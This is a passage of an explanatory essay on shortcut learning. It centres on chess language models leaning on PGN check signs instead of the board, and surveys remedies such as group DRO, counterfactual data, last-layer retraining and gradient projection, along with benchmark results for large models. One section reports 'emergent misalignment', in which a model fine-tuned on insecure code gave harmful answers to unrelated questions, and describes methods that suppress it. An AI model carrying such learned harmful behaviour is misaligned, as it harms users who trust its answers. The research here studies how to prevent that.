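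A transformer trained on 20 million games of the board game Othello was no more consistent on new tasks than an untrained one. Both networks gave matching answers about 70% of the time for games with the same board, and the trained one was worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found that the models tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves, which likely explains the result. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often got pieces wrong but still drew a board with the right set of legal moves, which was all that next-move prediction had required it to learn.

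A model that fails such a test may still have a consistent picture of the world that differs from the one the researchers had in mind. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) makes this case using planetary motion. It reports that transformers computed gravitational forces internally when given only the last two positions, but computed the shape of the orbit, as Kepler had, when given 100. Both methods predict the next position, but the second is little help with forces. The evidence comes from linear probes, which show more clearly that the models contained these quantities than that they used them.

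A similar experiment could test whether ChessGPT more readily identifies check by the + sign or by the attack on the king. A researcher would fine-tune it on a few hundred ordinary positions to answer whether the player to move is in check, then test it on texts in which the sign and the pieces disagree. Because both cues would fit the training examples, the model's answers to the new texts would show which one it had used. If it followed the sign, that would show a preference for the easier cue, but the model might still be able to find the attack.

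## How can data and training be designed to prevent it?

Most remedies for shortcuts rely on training examples in which the cue fails. Correct PGN has no such examples, so someone has to create them.

### Giving more weight to rare examples

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a method called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. It sorts the training examples into groups by label and cue, then trains the model to lower its loss in whichever group is currently worst:

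minimize over θ the largest, over all groups g, of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | g],

where θ stands for the model's weights and ℓ for its loss on one example.

One test of group DRO used MultiNLI, where sentences containing "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" often contradict the sentence before them. The three labels, each with and without such a word, make six groups. The smallest group, with 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, held sentences that contain a negation but still follow from the first sentence. BERT with ordinary training got 82.5% of the test examples right, but only 65.7% in its worst group. Group DRO alone barely helped (66.4%), because BERT could fit nearly all of its training examples, which left almost no loss to reduce in any group. When both methods were stopped early, group DRO reached 77.7% in the worst group, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training, but its average accuracy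 was 1.4 points lower.

A few counterexamples can be enough to reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut. In a set of 4,795 bird photographs, the smallest group had only 56 images, but group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group, still raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 86.0% when combined with early stopping. In PGN, the standard notation for chess games, two of the four groups have no examples, so group DRO has no loss to compute for them.

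Methods that find the exceptions automatically have the same problem. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) tested one that first trains a model on the cue alone. The method then weights each example by 1 − b, where b is the probability that this model gives to the right label. If the cue is the plus sign and the label is check, b is always close to 1, so all the examples get about the same tiny weight. Clark and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they added a token to each example that usually ruled out one of the three labels. Most weights were nearly equal, and reweighting raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 70.4%, when about 79% was possible.

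Reweighting can still work well on recent language models if their training examples differ in how much they encourage the shortcut. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied it to a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. Reward models tend to favour long or neatly formatted answers. The researchers measured how each training pair (a preferred and a rejected answer) affected the model's loss on a benchmark, and weighted the pairs accordingly. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on questions where style favoured the wrong answer, and overall accuracy did not fall.

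In PGN, positions with pins or attacked squares could play this role. Training on such positions helped Marosi and Antal's models respond to checks, so giving these positions more weight might help a model learn the underlying rule. Marosi and Antal didn't test this as a remedy, and the model could still use the check sign when it was in check.

### Writing the missing examples

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid workers to rewrite film reviews so that the verdict was reversed, keeping the text coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. Words such as "horror" and "romantic" usually stayed in, so across the original and rewritten reviews they appeared with both verdicts and no longer predicted either.

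The table gives accuracy for BERT and for a Bi-LSTM, an older and smaller kind of network.

| Training reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, rewritten reviews | Bi-LSTM, original reviews | Bi-LSTM, rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 87.4% | 82.2% | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| 3,400 original | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.4% | 59.6% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 rewritten | 88.5% | 95.1% | 81.5% | 92.0% |

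Adding rewritten reviews to the training data helped much more on rewritten reviews than doubling the number of original reviews did. On original reviews, BERT scored 1.7 points lower with the rewritten reviews in its training data than with the same amount of ordinary data. The rewriting took about five minutes per review, and the whole study, which also covered sentence pairs, cost $10,778.

A chess program can easily delete the plus signs that mark check from millions of games. But omitting the sign makes the PGN incorrect, whereas a rewritten review is still ordinary English. A model trained on both marked and unmarked games may learn to tell them apart and use the rule only in the unmarked ones. Kaushik and colleagues considered a similar risk and found that BERT could distinguish rewritten reviews from originals 77.3% of the time.

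Counterexamples also need variety. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) explains that they can fail when several features determine the label and the edits change only a few of them. If someone deleted check signs only after queen checks, a model might learn to rely on queens near the king and still miss checks from knights.

Developers now automate some of this work. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a system that looks for surface features a reward model seems to favour, then adds one to the worse answer in each pair while trying not to change its content or quality. Further training teaches the reward model to rate the better answer higher. The chess equivalent is adding a plus sign to a move that doesn't give check. The Oxford team's run with false signs broke the model, though probably because of a fault in the set-up.

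Training on many different shortcuts may also help with ones the developer hasn't thought of. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports evidence of this in models that read both images and text. Fine-tuning on a varied set of misleading cues improved accuracy on cues left out of the training, while prompting didn't help. Using a larger share of misleading examples further improved accuracy on the left-out cues but lowered it on ordinary images.

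Editing the inputs can help even without retraining. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) have a second model rewrite each input with the cue changed, then take a weighted average of the main model's predictions. Their best version came close to models fine-tuned on balanced data. They also proved that the ideal weights depend on the training data, so in general nobody can work them out from the trained model and unlabelled inputs alone. For chess, a simpler solution is to have a program compute the correct sign and add it before the model reads the game.

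### Changing what the notation reveals

Training on games without plus signs, or on UCI notation, removes this shortcut completely, because a model can't rely on a sign it has never seen. One drawback is less supervision, because the model no longer has to predict whether each move gives check. Another is that users will often supply ordinary PGN, which a program must then convert.

Random omission partly avoids both drawbacks. The toy model and the experiments with random piece labels suggest that even a modest share of unmarked examples can keep the model using the rule, but the method of omission matters. If a program drops each sign independently, the training data will rarely include a long game with no signs. If it instead removes every sign from some games, the model may still rely on the notation in a game where earlier checks had signs and the latest one doesn't. A mixture of the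 two methods would cover both a handwritten score sheet with no signs and a file with one missing.

Clark and colleagues provide some evidence on how making a cue useless in training affects accuracy. They added a token to sentence pairs, and the token matched the correct label 80% of the time. A model trained on this data scored 86.5% on tests where the token stayed reliable but 69.4% on tests where it was random. A model trained with random tokens scored 78.9% on both. Randomizing the token in training therefore raised accuracy by 9.5 points when the token was random in testing and lowered it by 7.6 points when the token was reliable. Omitting plus signs should lower accuracy less than this, because the signs that remain are still correct.

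An attention mask might remove the shortcut while keeping all of the supervision. The model would still have to predict each plus sign, but the mask would hide the sign from every later prediction. The model would therefore practise detecting checks without being able to use the sign to predict the reply. The developer would also have to renumber the later characters, since a gap in their positions would reveal the sign. Neither student team tried this, and it requires changes to the training code as well as the data.

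The order of the text can matter too. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, returned to the path-star puzzle, where teacher forcing lets a model copy most of a path without learning to choose its first step. They copied some later points on the path and inserted them before that first step, between two special tokens. The model had to predict these points too, so it had to plan before it was given the start of the path. The researchers left the first step out of the insertion because including it would have allowed the same shortcut. They kept half of the training examples in their normal order.

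They fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters on 200,000 puzzles. These are the results when the inserted section varied from example to example:

| Puzzle | Ordinary training | With insertions, writing the path directly | With insertions, writing some later points first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths, length 5 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 paths, length 5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 paths, length 5 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
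| 2 paths, length 10 | 50% | 50% | 91% |

Unlike multi-token training, this doesn't require changing the model's architecture. But the results don't carry over to every model. Mamba, which uses a different architecture, solved the puzzles with 2 and 5 short paths after the same training but stayed at about 5% accuracy on the one with 20.

Training with insertions may make a model worse at ordinary writing. When neither model was given a goal for the ending, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred short stories from the model trained with insertions to those from a normally trained model only 40% of the time. When a goal was given, it preferred the stories from the model trained with insertions 77% of the time, even though the normally trained model was prompted with examples. Thankaraj and colleagues attributed the 40% result to preferences about endings and found no clear loss of coherence or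 creativity.

*FORT-Searcher* (2026) describes a related problem in training search agents, which look up information in several steps. Their training questions can give away something the agent should have had to find. For example, if an agent has to identify a company and then find one of its patents, a question that quotes the patent number lets it skip the first step. *FORT-Searcher* calls such details exposed constants and builds questions that avoid them, as well as single clues that narrow the answer down too far. Removing these shortcuts can require writing a new question, rather than just deleting a mark such as a plus sign.

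### Training beside a shortcut-only model

A developer can also leave the data alone and change how the model learns from it. In the main method that Clark and colleagues proposed, the shortcut-only model stays in place during training and its predictions are multiplied by the main model's:

p̂ ∝ p × b.

Here p is the main model's probability for each label, b is the shortcut-only model's, and p̂ is the combined probability used to compute the loss. Training changes only the main model, which then makes predictions alone at test time.

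Suppose there are three labels, and the shortcut-only model gives 80% to the label the cue suggests and 10% to each of the others. The main model starts by giving each label a third, so the combined probabilities are also 80%, 10% and 10%. The training push on the main model's score for the right label equals 1 minus that label's combined probability. This is 0.2 when the cue is right and 0.9 when it's wrong. Without the shortcut-only model, it would be 0.67 in both cases. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples the cue gets wrong.

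If a marker is always right, b is 1 for the correct label and the push is zero, so the main model would learn nothing about check from any example. Clark and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem. Examples that the shortcut solves contribute little, so the method in effect shrinks the training set.

The method can work well when cues are imperfect. When the token that had been right 80% of the time became random, the method raised accuracy from 69.4% to 76.3%. A version that learns how much weight to give the shortcut-only model on each example raised accuracy on a set of image questions from 39.2% to 52.1%, though the researchers had tuned one setting on the test data. The same version raised the score on reading questions with misleading sentences added from 42.5 to 51.8, but lowered it on ordinary questions from 80.6 to 75.9. With BERT, simple reweighting did better than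 any of the combined models on a test built to expose reliance on shared words.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) returns to the version that multiplies the two models' predictions, and notes that the second model increases the compute needed for training.

### Retraining only the last layer

A model may contain the right information but give the shortcut too much weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed a remedy that takes little compute. They train a network normally, then retrain only its last layer from scratch on a small dataset where every combination of cue and label is equally common.

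On MultiNLI, this raised BERT's accuracy on the worst group from 65.9% to 74.7% and lowered average accuracy by less than a percentage point. On detecting toxic online comments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1% but lowered average accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2%.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested cues that were never wrong in training, as in PGN. They trained a network on bird photographs where every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. In the worst group of ordinary test images it scored 38.4%, but when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey it scored 94%. The network had learned to recognize the birds, but its predictions followed the background when the two conflicted. However, it had already trained on a large general collection of images, which may have taught it much of what it needed.

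They then trained networks without that advantage on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, in which a simple digit always matched a harder image below it. The networks again relied entirely on the digit. A new last layer could still recover the lower image well when it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but much less well when it showed a car or a truck. A perfectly reliable cue can therefore leave the harder feature intact or stop the network from learning it properly, depending on how much harder that feature is.

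Later work found limits to the method. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied it to medical data and found that retrained models remained susceptible to misleading cues. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated reports that it helps even when the new data are as unbalanced as the old. Using BERT and image networks, they found no improvement when the balance was the same. The earlier gains came mainly from procedures that had implicitly improved the balance. Retraining ChessGPT's last layer on more PGN would therefore probably not help.

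Retraining the last layer on games without plus signs could also help show what information the model already had. If the share of legal replies to check rose to about the 92.2% that the Oxford team reached, the activations must already have contained most of what the model needs to respond legally. If it didn't, the model might never have detected the check, or the information might not have reached the last layer in a usable form.

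### Removing the shortcut inside the model

Fine-tuning can teach a model more than the developer intended. In one case, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to prevent such side effects.

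The first is concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. The developer first finds a direction in the model's activations that represents the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, the method removes that direction from the activations, so the model can't use the concept while it learns the task. If h is an activation vector and v is a direction of length 1, the edited vector is

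h′ = h − (v · h)v.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report that such methods reduce bias but have two drawbacks. Someone has to identify and label the concept in advance, and removing the concept's direction can hurt task performance if the model also uses it for legitimate purposes.

Both drawbacks would be serious for the plus sign. As with probes, a developer can't tell from ordinary games whether a direction represents the sign or the attack. If it represents the model's overall conclusion that there is a check, removing it would also remove what the model had worked out from the pieces. To find out, the developer would need the mismatched texts that separate the sign from the attack, and could simply train on those instead.

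Their own method, GRASP, doesn't need a label. It first fine-tunes the model normally with small added weight matrices and looks at the total change ΔW in each part of the network. A singular value decomposition splits that change into separate patterns, ordered by strength. GRASP takes the strongest, given by two unit vectors u and v, discards the fine-tuned weights and starts again. This time it removes the pattern from every gradient g before updating the weights:

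g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ,

where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the pattern the gradient contains. The model keeps whatever it already knew along that pattern but learns almost nothing new along it.

In a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on insecure code, GRASP removed all the misaligned answers and kept 98% of the gain on the task. In a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it cut misaligned answers to about a fifth. The method assumes that the unwanted pattern is the same across examples and stronger than anything the model learns from the task. It also needs an original model that doesn't yet have the shortcut. ChessGPT learned to read plus signs while training from scratch, so there is no earlier version to protect.

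Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, found shortcuts at the opposite end of the same decomposition. They kept only the strongest patterns in ΔW, without retraining. On the online comments, this shrank the accuracy gap caused by the shortcut by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The results may differ because the data differ. Every example of insecure code came from the same malicious persona, while the cue in the comments accompanies the label only some of the time. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that the strongest pattern, or the weakest, is the shortcut.

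Another option is to suppress features while the model is in use. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a method that compares answers differing in style, identifies the SAE features that respond to the difference, and turns them off in a reward model. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points where style favored the wrong answer. Turning off ChessGPT's check features would be less useful, because they almost never activate when the check sign is missing, which is where the model's predictions need improvement.

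### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

If two cues both predict the answer, a model that can no longer use one may turn to the other. Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), where models had to tell city cars from country cars in pictures. In training, the background matched the type of car 95% of the time, and so did a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The table shows how far accuracy fell when only one of the cues was wrong.

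| Training | Wrong background | Wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Group DRO, with labels for both cues | 10.9 points | 3.6 points |
| Group DRO, with labels for the background only | 4.2 points | 26.9 points |
| Group DRO, with labels for the object only | 31.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 points | 2.7 points |

Correcting for only one cue more than doubled the damage from the other. Last-layer retraining had a smaller side effect of the same kind. The researchers' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several last layers on top of one network, each on images with a different cue altered. Another small classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new image resembles and weights the layers accordingly. The developer has to know the cues in advance but doesn't have to label them in every image.

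The 2024 survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* listed the interaction between shortcuts in language models as a question for future research. In the reward-model experiment by Wang and colleagues, reducing the style bias made the model worse on part of a safety test, and they traced this side effect to a small class of training pairs.

A chess model without plus signs could similarly fall back on rough cues, such as a queen or rook landing near the king.

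### Keep, omit or remove?

The choice depends mainly on what the model will read in use.

1. If someone needed the answer to write the marker, as with atom-mapping numbers, remove it from the input. Then put the rest of the text into a standard form, so that its order doesn't reveal the same thing.
2. If the marker is redundant and will always be present and correct, keep it. A chess site whose software writes every game in PGN has little reason to do anything else. The same applies if a program can restore missing signs before the model reads them.
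3. If the marker will sometimes be missing, omit it at random in training, from whole texts as well as from single places. Choose the rate by testing on unmarked text, since a low one worked best for piece labels in chess and a high one worked well for web addresses.
4. If the marker will never be present, leave it out of the input. When data are scarce, it may still help as something to predict, or as an occasional label during training.
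5. If the model already depends on the marker, fine-tune it on unmarked text mixed with some ordinary text. Fine-tune a second copy on the same texts with every marker kept, to measure how much of the improvement comes from the extra training.

Afterwards, the developer should test the model with and without the marker, on new examples in the format users will supply. For chess, the developer should test positions both in and out of check, and report separate results for discovered checks, double checks and checks from each kind of piece. The developer should also test short inputs separately, because the models trained on artificial grammars failed badly on short prompts while their average loss looked normal.

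The developer should also measure how much the model relies on other cues before and after the change. In chess, for example, the developer can compare the model's predictions for queen moves that land near the king and give check with its predictions for similar moves where another piece blocks the check. If the model now treats both as checks, it has replaced one shortcut with another.

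## Do larger and newer models still depend on surface form?

The check-marker result comes from one model with 25 million parameters. Nobody appears to have published the same test on a larger chess model or on a general language model such as GPT-5, so we don't know how much today's models rely on the plus sign. Researchers have instead tested larger models with unfamiliar positions, extra hints or a different notation. In unfamiliar positions, general language models make many illegal moves when they have to answer immediately, and far fewer when they can reason first.

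### Does size help?

Marosi and Antal trained chess models with up to 3 billion parameters, keeping only a tenth of the replies to check in the training loss. With fewer of these replies, a model's general prediction error had to fall further before it answered checks well, by roughly the same amount at every size. Their results suggest that increasing size alone wouldn't fix a weakness at answering check.

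The gap also grew as models improved. In models trained without any replies to check, as general error fell from 2.6 to 1.8 nats (a unit like the bit, but based on natural logarithms), the odds of choosing a legal reply fell by a further factor of four relative to those of normally trained models. But better models needed less data to close the gap. The most advanced of them needed less than 1% of the data that a new model would need to reach the same level, not counting a short warm-up.

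If a model gets less practice at finding attacks because it can read the plus sign, a larger ChessGPT might have the same weakness but be easier to fix. The comparison with Marosi and Antal is loose, because they removed the training signal, while the plus sign only makes it easier to satisfy.

The UCI model that Balogh and Jelasity trained on ChessGPT's games is larger, with 86 million parameters. At least 99.75% of its moves in ordinary test games were legal. Against an opponent playing random legal moves, it made an illegal move in 10.7% of games that began with familiar openings and 49.5% of games that began with 60 random moves. UCI has no plus signs, so a missing marker can't explain these errors. The model apparently still depended on positions like those in its training games.

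### General language models in unfamiliar positions

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested general language models by asking them for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third were opening positions that occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third came from playing ten random moves for each side. For the last third, a program placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

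The models received each position in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), which describes the board row by row and doesn't mention check. In FEN, the queen check on h4 looks like this:

rnb1kbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4PP1q/8/PPPP2PP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 1 3

Capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and digits give the number of empty squares. The "w" means White is to move. To detect that White is in check, a model has to work out the diagonal from the "q" in the fifth group to the "K" in the last.

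| Share of illegal moves | Common openings | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

(The GPT-5 figures come from the moves it gave in UCI notation, and the others from moves in standard notation.)

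The figure for Claude on random positions is partly an artefact of a limit on answer length. Claude often reached the limit because it began with an explanation, against instructions. Excluding those answers, its rate was 54.3%, although the remaining positions may have been easier.

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence that the models generalize poorly, since the rules are the same in every position. But the player to move is in check in only 0.4% of the common openings and 3.4% of the positions after random moves, compared with 54.0% of the random placements, and check makes most natural moves illegal. In the random placements, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of checks (about 59 moves) and 0.9% of other positions (about 2), so its difficulty was almost entirely with check.

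Unfamiliarity probably matters too. The same model made no illegal moves in the 17 checks that arose after random moves. If its true error rate in those checks had been 21.9%, it would have had only about a 1.5% chance of doing so. Random placement may also produce harder checks, such as double checks, but for the models without reasoning, illegal moves became more common in random placements even when the king wasn't in check.

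This is the best evidence so far on whether large models can detect check without a marker. They often miss it when they answer immediately but usually detect it when they reason. In one of the random placements, White was in check and had a pawn close to promotion. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning proposed a knight capture that left the king in check. With moderate reasoning, it found a legal capture, but one that threw away a winning position. Pleiss and colleagues never supplied a check sign, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would rely on one.

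They also report that progress is slowing. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the average loss per move, as judged by Stockfish, fell by 70% in common openings but by only 6% in random placements. That comparison uses GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Moderate reasoning reduced the loss in random placements by 65%, so the comparison omits much of the improvement. Pleiss and colleagues object, correctly, that reasoning gained less per 1,000 tokens in unfamiliar positions. But GPT-5 also wrote about five times as many tokens there as in common openings, and if most of the benefit comes early in an answer, the average gain per token will be lower for longer answers.

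Other tests show better results on the rules of chess. *ChessQA* is a set of chess questions for language models. Its easiest category covers skills such as naming a legal move, detecting a check and updating the board after several moves. According to the Lichess blog post *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?*, GPT-5 with reasoning scored 97% in this category. But *ChessQA* (2025) reports persistent weaknesses in all five categories across the models it tested.

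### A small model that beats larger ones at puzzles

High scores on chess puzzles can also come from narrow training. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a character-level model with 25 million parameters, the same size as ChessGPT. The best version was trained on 13.4 million pairs of a position and its best move, nearly all from Lichess puzzles. Tang tested it on 300 new puzzles that end in checkmate within one to three moves, for a total of 600 positions to solve.

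KinGPT found the best move in 84.6% of positions, compared with 27.9% for Feng et al.'s ChessGPT, which has 3 billion parameters. KinGPT also scored 70.3% on the first moves of puzzles from 20 categories, compared with 53.6% for C1-4B, a chess model with 4 billion parameters. The second comparison is less exact because the models were tested on different samples of puzzles.

Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the scores of chess-trained language models. The results show that a high puzzle score doesn't require general ability, since KinGPT can only suggest chess moves, but they leave open how it finds those moves. It had not seen the test positions, and 99.5% of its moves were legal, so it must have learned something that carries over to new boards. It was also trained far more on this task than the models it beat.

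Tang trained another version only on positions from games that Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself. This model found the best move 2.2% of the time, and only 28.3% of its moves were legal. Tang attributes the illegal moves to the kind of positions it trained on. But it trained on only about 55,000 positions, some 240 times fewer than the best version, which could explain much of the difference.

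One of Tang's prompts comes close to testing a redundant marker on larger models. It includes the number of moves the model needs to force checkmate, which the position and the rules already determine.

| Model | Legal moves | Legal moves, mate announced | Best move | Best move, mate announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng et al.'s ChessGPT, base version | 83.7% | 81.0% | 27.9% | 30.5% |
| Feng et al.'s ChessGPT, chat version | 76.3% | 66.3% | 21.3% | 25.8% |
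| RedPajama, 3 billion parameters | 19.3% | 3.1% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenLLaMA, 3 billion parameters | 5.5% | 20.0% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

RedPajama and OpenLLaMA are general language models without special chess training. The announcement cut RedPajama's legal moves to about a sixth and nearly quadrupled OpenLLaMA's, although the models are the same size and Tang says they trained on the same text. The positions were identical, so the rules of chess can't explain either change. A line of text in the prompt can therefore greatly affect how often a weak model makes legal moves.

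For the chess-trained models, the announcement raised best-move accuracy slightly, and the rise could be due to chance. Feng et al. had reported a much larger rise for ChessGPT, from 26.5% to 71.4%. But their puzzles were all checkmates in one move, while Tang's included longer ones, so the announcement may help mainly when the mate is immediate. Adding a hint that a model didn't have in training is also a different test from removing a sign that was always there.

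### What a rule checker can and can't fix

Tang also paired the models with a program that checks each move. The model gets up to ten attempts. If a move is illegal, the program rejects it and lists the legal ones. If the move is legal but not good enough, the program prompts the model for another.

With this checker, RedPajama produced a legal move in 95.3% of positions, compared with 19.3% on a single attempt. With ten tries and no checker, it produced at least one legal move in 50.8% of positions, so part of the gain came from the extra attempts. The rest may come largely from copying from the list. The checker didn't help the base version of Feng et al.'s ChessGPT, which reached 99.5% with ten tries alone and 98.3% with the checker.

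RedPajama's best-move accuracy rose from 1.2% to 21.2%, but this is not evidence that it plays better chess. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a program that picked nine different ones at random after one failed attempt would include the best move 30% of the time. The checker makes the combined system much more reliable without teaching the model the rules. That may be enough for someone who only needs legal moves, and it works whether or not the model detects checks.

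### A transformer that mostly keeps to the rules

The strongest evidence against dependence on familiar positions comes from Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a model with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions in FEN, each labelled with Stockfish's preferred move. Before training, they removed every position where a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the model on these kinds of positions and on others even further from its training data.

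| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the removed piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
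| Two to four rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The model followed the rules far better than the general language models did when they ran without reasoning. It made only four illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles, all with pinned pieces, although 342 of the positions contained a pin. FEN marks neither pins nor checks, so the model had learned to detect most attacks on the king from the placement of the pieces alone.

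The model made illegal moves more often as the positions became stranger. In the rooks-and-knights positions, nearly a tenth of its moves were illegal. Black had only a king, so White couldn't be in check, and missed checks can't explain these errors.

Agreement with Stockfish is a less reliable measure, because it depends on how many good moves there are. A puzzle usually has one, while a starting position has several and a player with 15 extra knights may have dozens. Full games are a better test of strategy. In ordinary chess, the model finished below the two strongest of five weakened versions of Stockfish and above the other three. In Chess960, it finished above only the weakest. It also played Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. About 96% of its Horde moves were legal, but it finished last. It still won 76 of its 250 games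 as Black, though it had never trained for that goal.

The model showed less of a weakness against human opponents. Its Lichess rating was 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960, but only 1178 in Horde. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Chess960's shuffled starting positions also hurt people, who rely on memorized openings too, whereas Stockfish searches for moves the same way in Chess960 as in ordinary chess.

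The conflict between these results and those for general language models is smaller than it seems. Mészáros and colleagues trained their model only on chess, and many of the unfamiliar positions they tested it on came from real games. Pleiss and colleagues placed the pieces at random, which left a king in check in more than half the positions. Running the chess transformer on those random positions would show how much of the difference in results comes from the training and how much from the test. Both teams have released their code.

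### The same chess in a different notation

There is little evidence on whether large models depend on surface form. Changing the notation without changing the position would test this more directly.

Pleiss and colleagues asked for each move in both UCI and standard notation. Averaged over the three sets of positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave a legal move 70.3% of the time in UCI and 66.2% in standard notation, and the general pattern of results was the same in both. But each answer included both versions, with UCI first, so the model could translate that move into standard notation. Some of the errors in standard notation may be translation mistakes, such as failing to specify which of two knights moves. Pleiss and colleagues didn't vary the input notation.

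*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) reports the opposite, that language models made fewer illegal moves in PGN-style notation than in UCI. It gives no figures, but suggests this is because the models had seen more chess written that way. If so, making legal moves depends on familiarity with the notation as well as the position.

In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, Junkin and Nathanson (2025) trained separate models of about 1.3 billion parameters on PGN games and on FEN positions. Nearly all the models' moves were legal, but the PGN model found Stockfish's best move only 40% of the time, compared with 58% and just over 60% for two FEN models. The researchers argue that a model reading PGN has to reconstruct the board before choosing a move. However, the training positions came from different sources, and the prompts for at least one of the FEN models listed the legal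 moves, so its near-perfect legality is weak evidence that it knew the rules.

Rotating or mirroring the board also changes the text. Without pawns or castling, a quarter turn preserves every relation between the pieces, so the evaluation should stay the same. The Lichess post describes a study by Song and colleagues in which GPT-5.1 changed its evaluation by about 25 pawns on average after such a turn, while DeepSeek and Kimi were much more consistent. GPT-5.1 wasn't in its more thorough reasoning mode, and the change may have been so large partly because its numerical evaluations are unstable anyway. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also describes a comparison between FEN and a plain-language description generated from it, which would keep the position the same.

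People seem to cope better with a change of symbols than models do. Pleiss and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which players had to detect double checks, with the pieces shown either as the usual symbols or as letters. The letters slowed the players down, but both novices and experts made errors less than 1% of the time. The task was much simpler than choosing a move, so these results aren't a human baseline for the tests above.

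In mathematics, the GSM-Symbolic test turns school problems into templates and varies details such as names and numbers. Its developers took drops in accuracy as a sign of fragile reasoning. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) notes that a 2026 re-evaluation by Długosz and colleagues found statistical problems and differences in the range of numbers used, and that models failed in different ways. Larger numbers can make the arithmetic harder, so a drop doesn't necessarily come from the new wording. In code, the security models that lost accuracy after harmless rewrites date from before 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

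### What success at harder problems shows

By late 2026, language models had done mathematics that rules out surface cues as a general explanation of their abilities. In September, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The public model GPT-6 Astra contributed new results on the gaps between prime numbers. No training text contained these answers, and finding them required long chains of correct steps.

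Yet the same models can be unremarkable at chess. Pricope cites ratings for Astra, as of October 2026, of 1531 at high reasoning effort and 1745 at the highest setting. These ratings measure playing strength, not how often Astra's moves are legal.

Pricope also tested Astra on *retrograde analysis*, in which the solver works out how a position could have arisen. Astra failed to give the required answer in 22 of 24 attempts without tools and 18 of 24 when it could run code. In one case it generated an argument that no game of 45 single moves could reach a position, because a pawn on g6 would block a bishop. In a valid solution, the bishop passes through g6 before the pawn gets there. Pricope suspects that Astra's training data contained few worked explanations of such problems, but didn't measure this. The failure rate overstates the difficulty of such problems in general, because Pricope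 chose the tasks partly because Astra had failed them.

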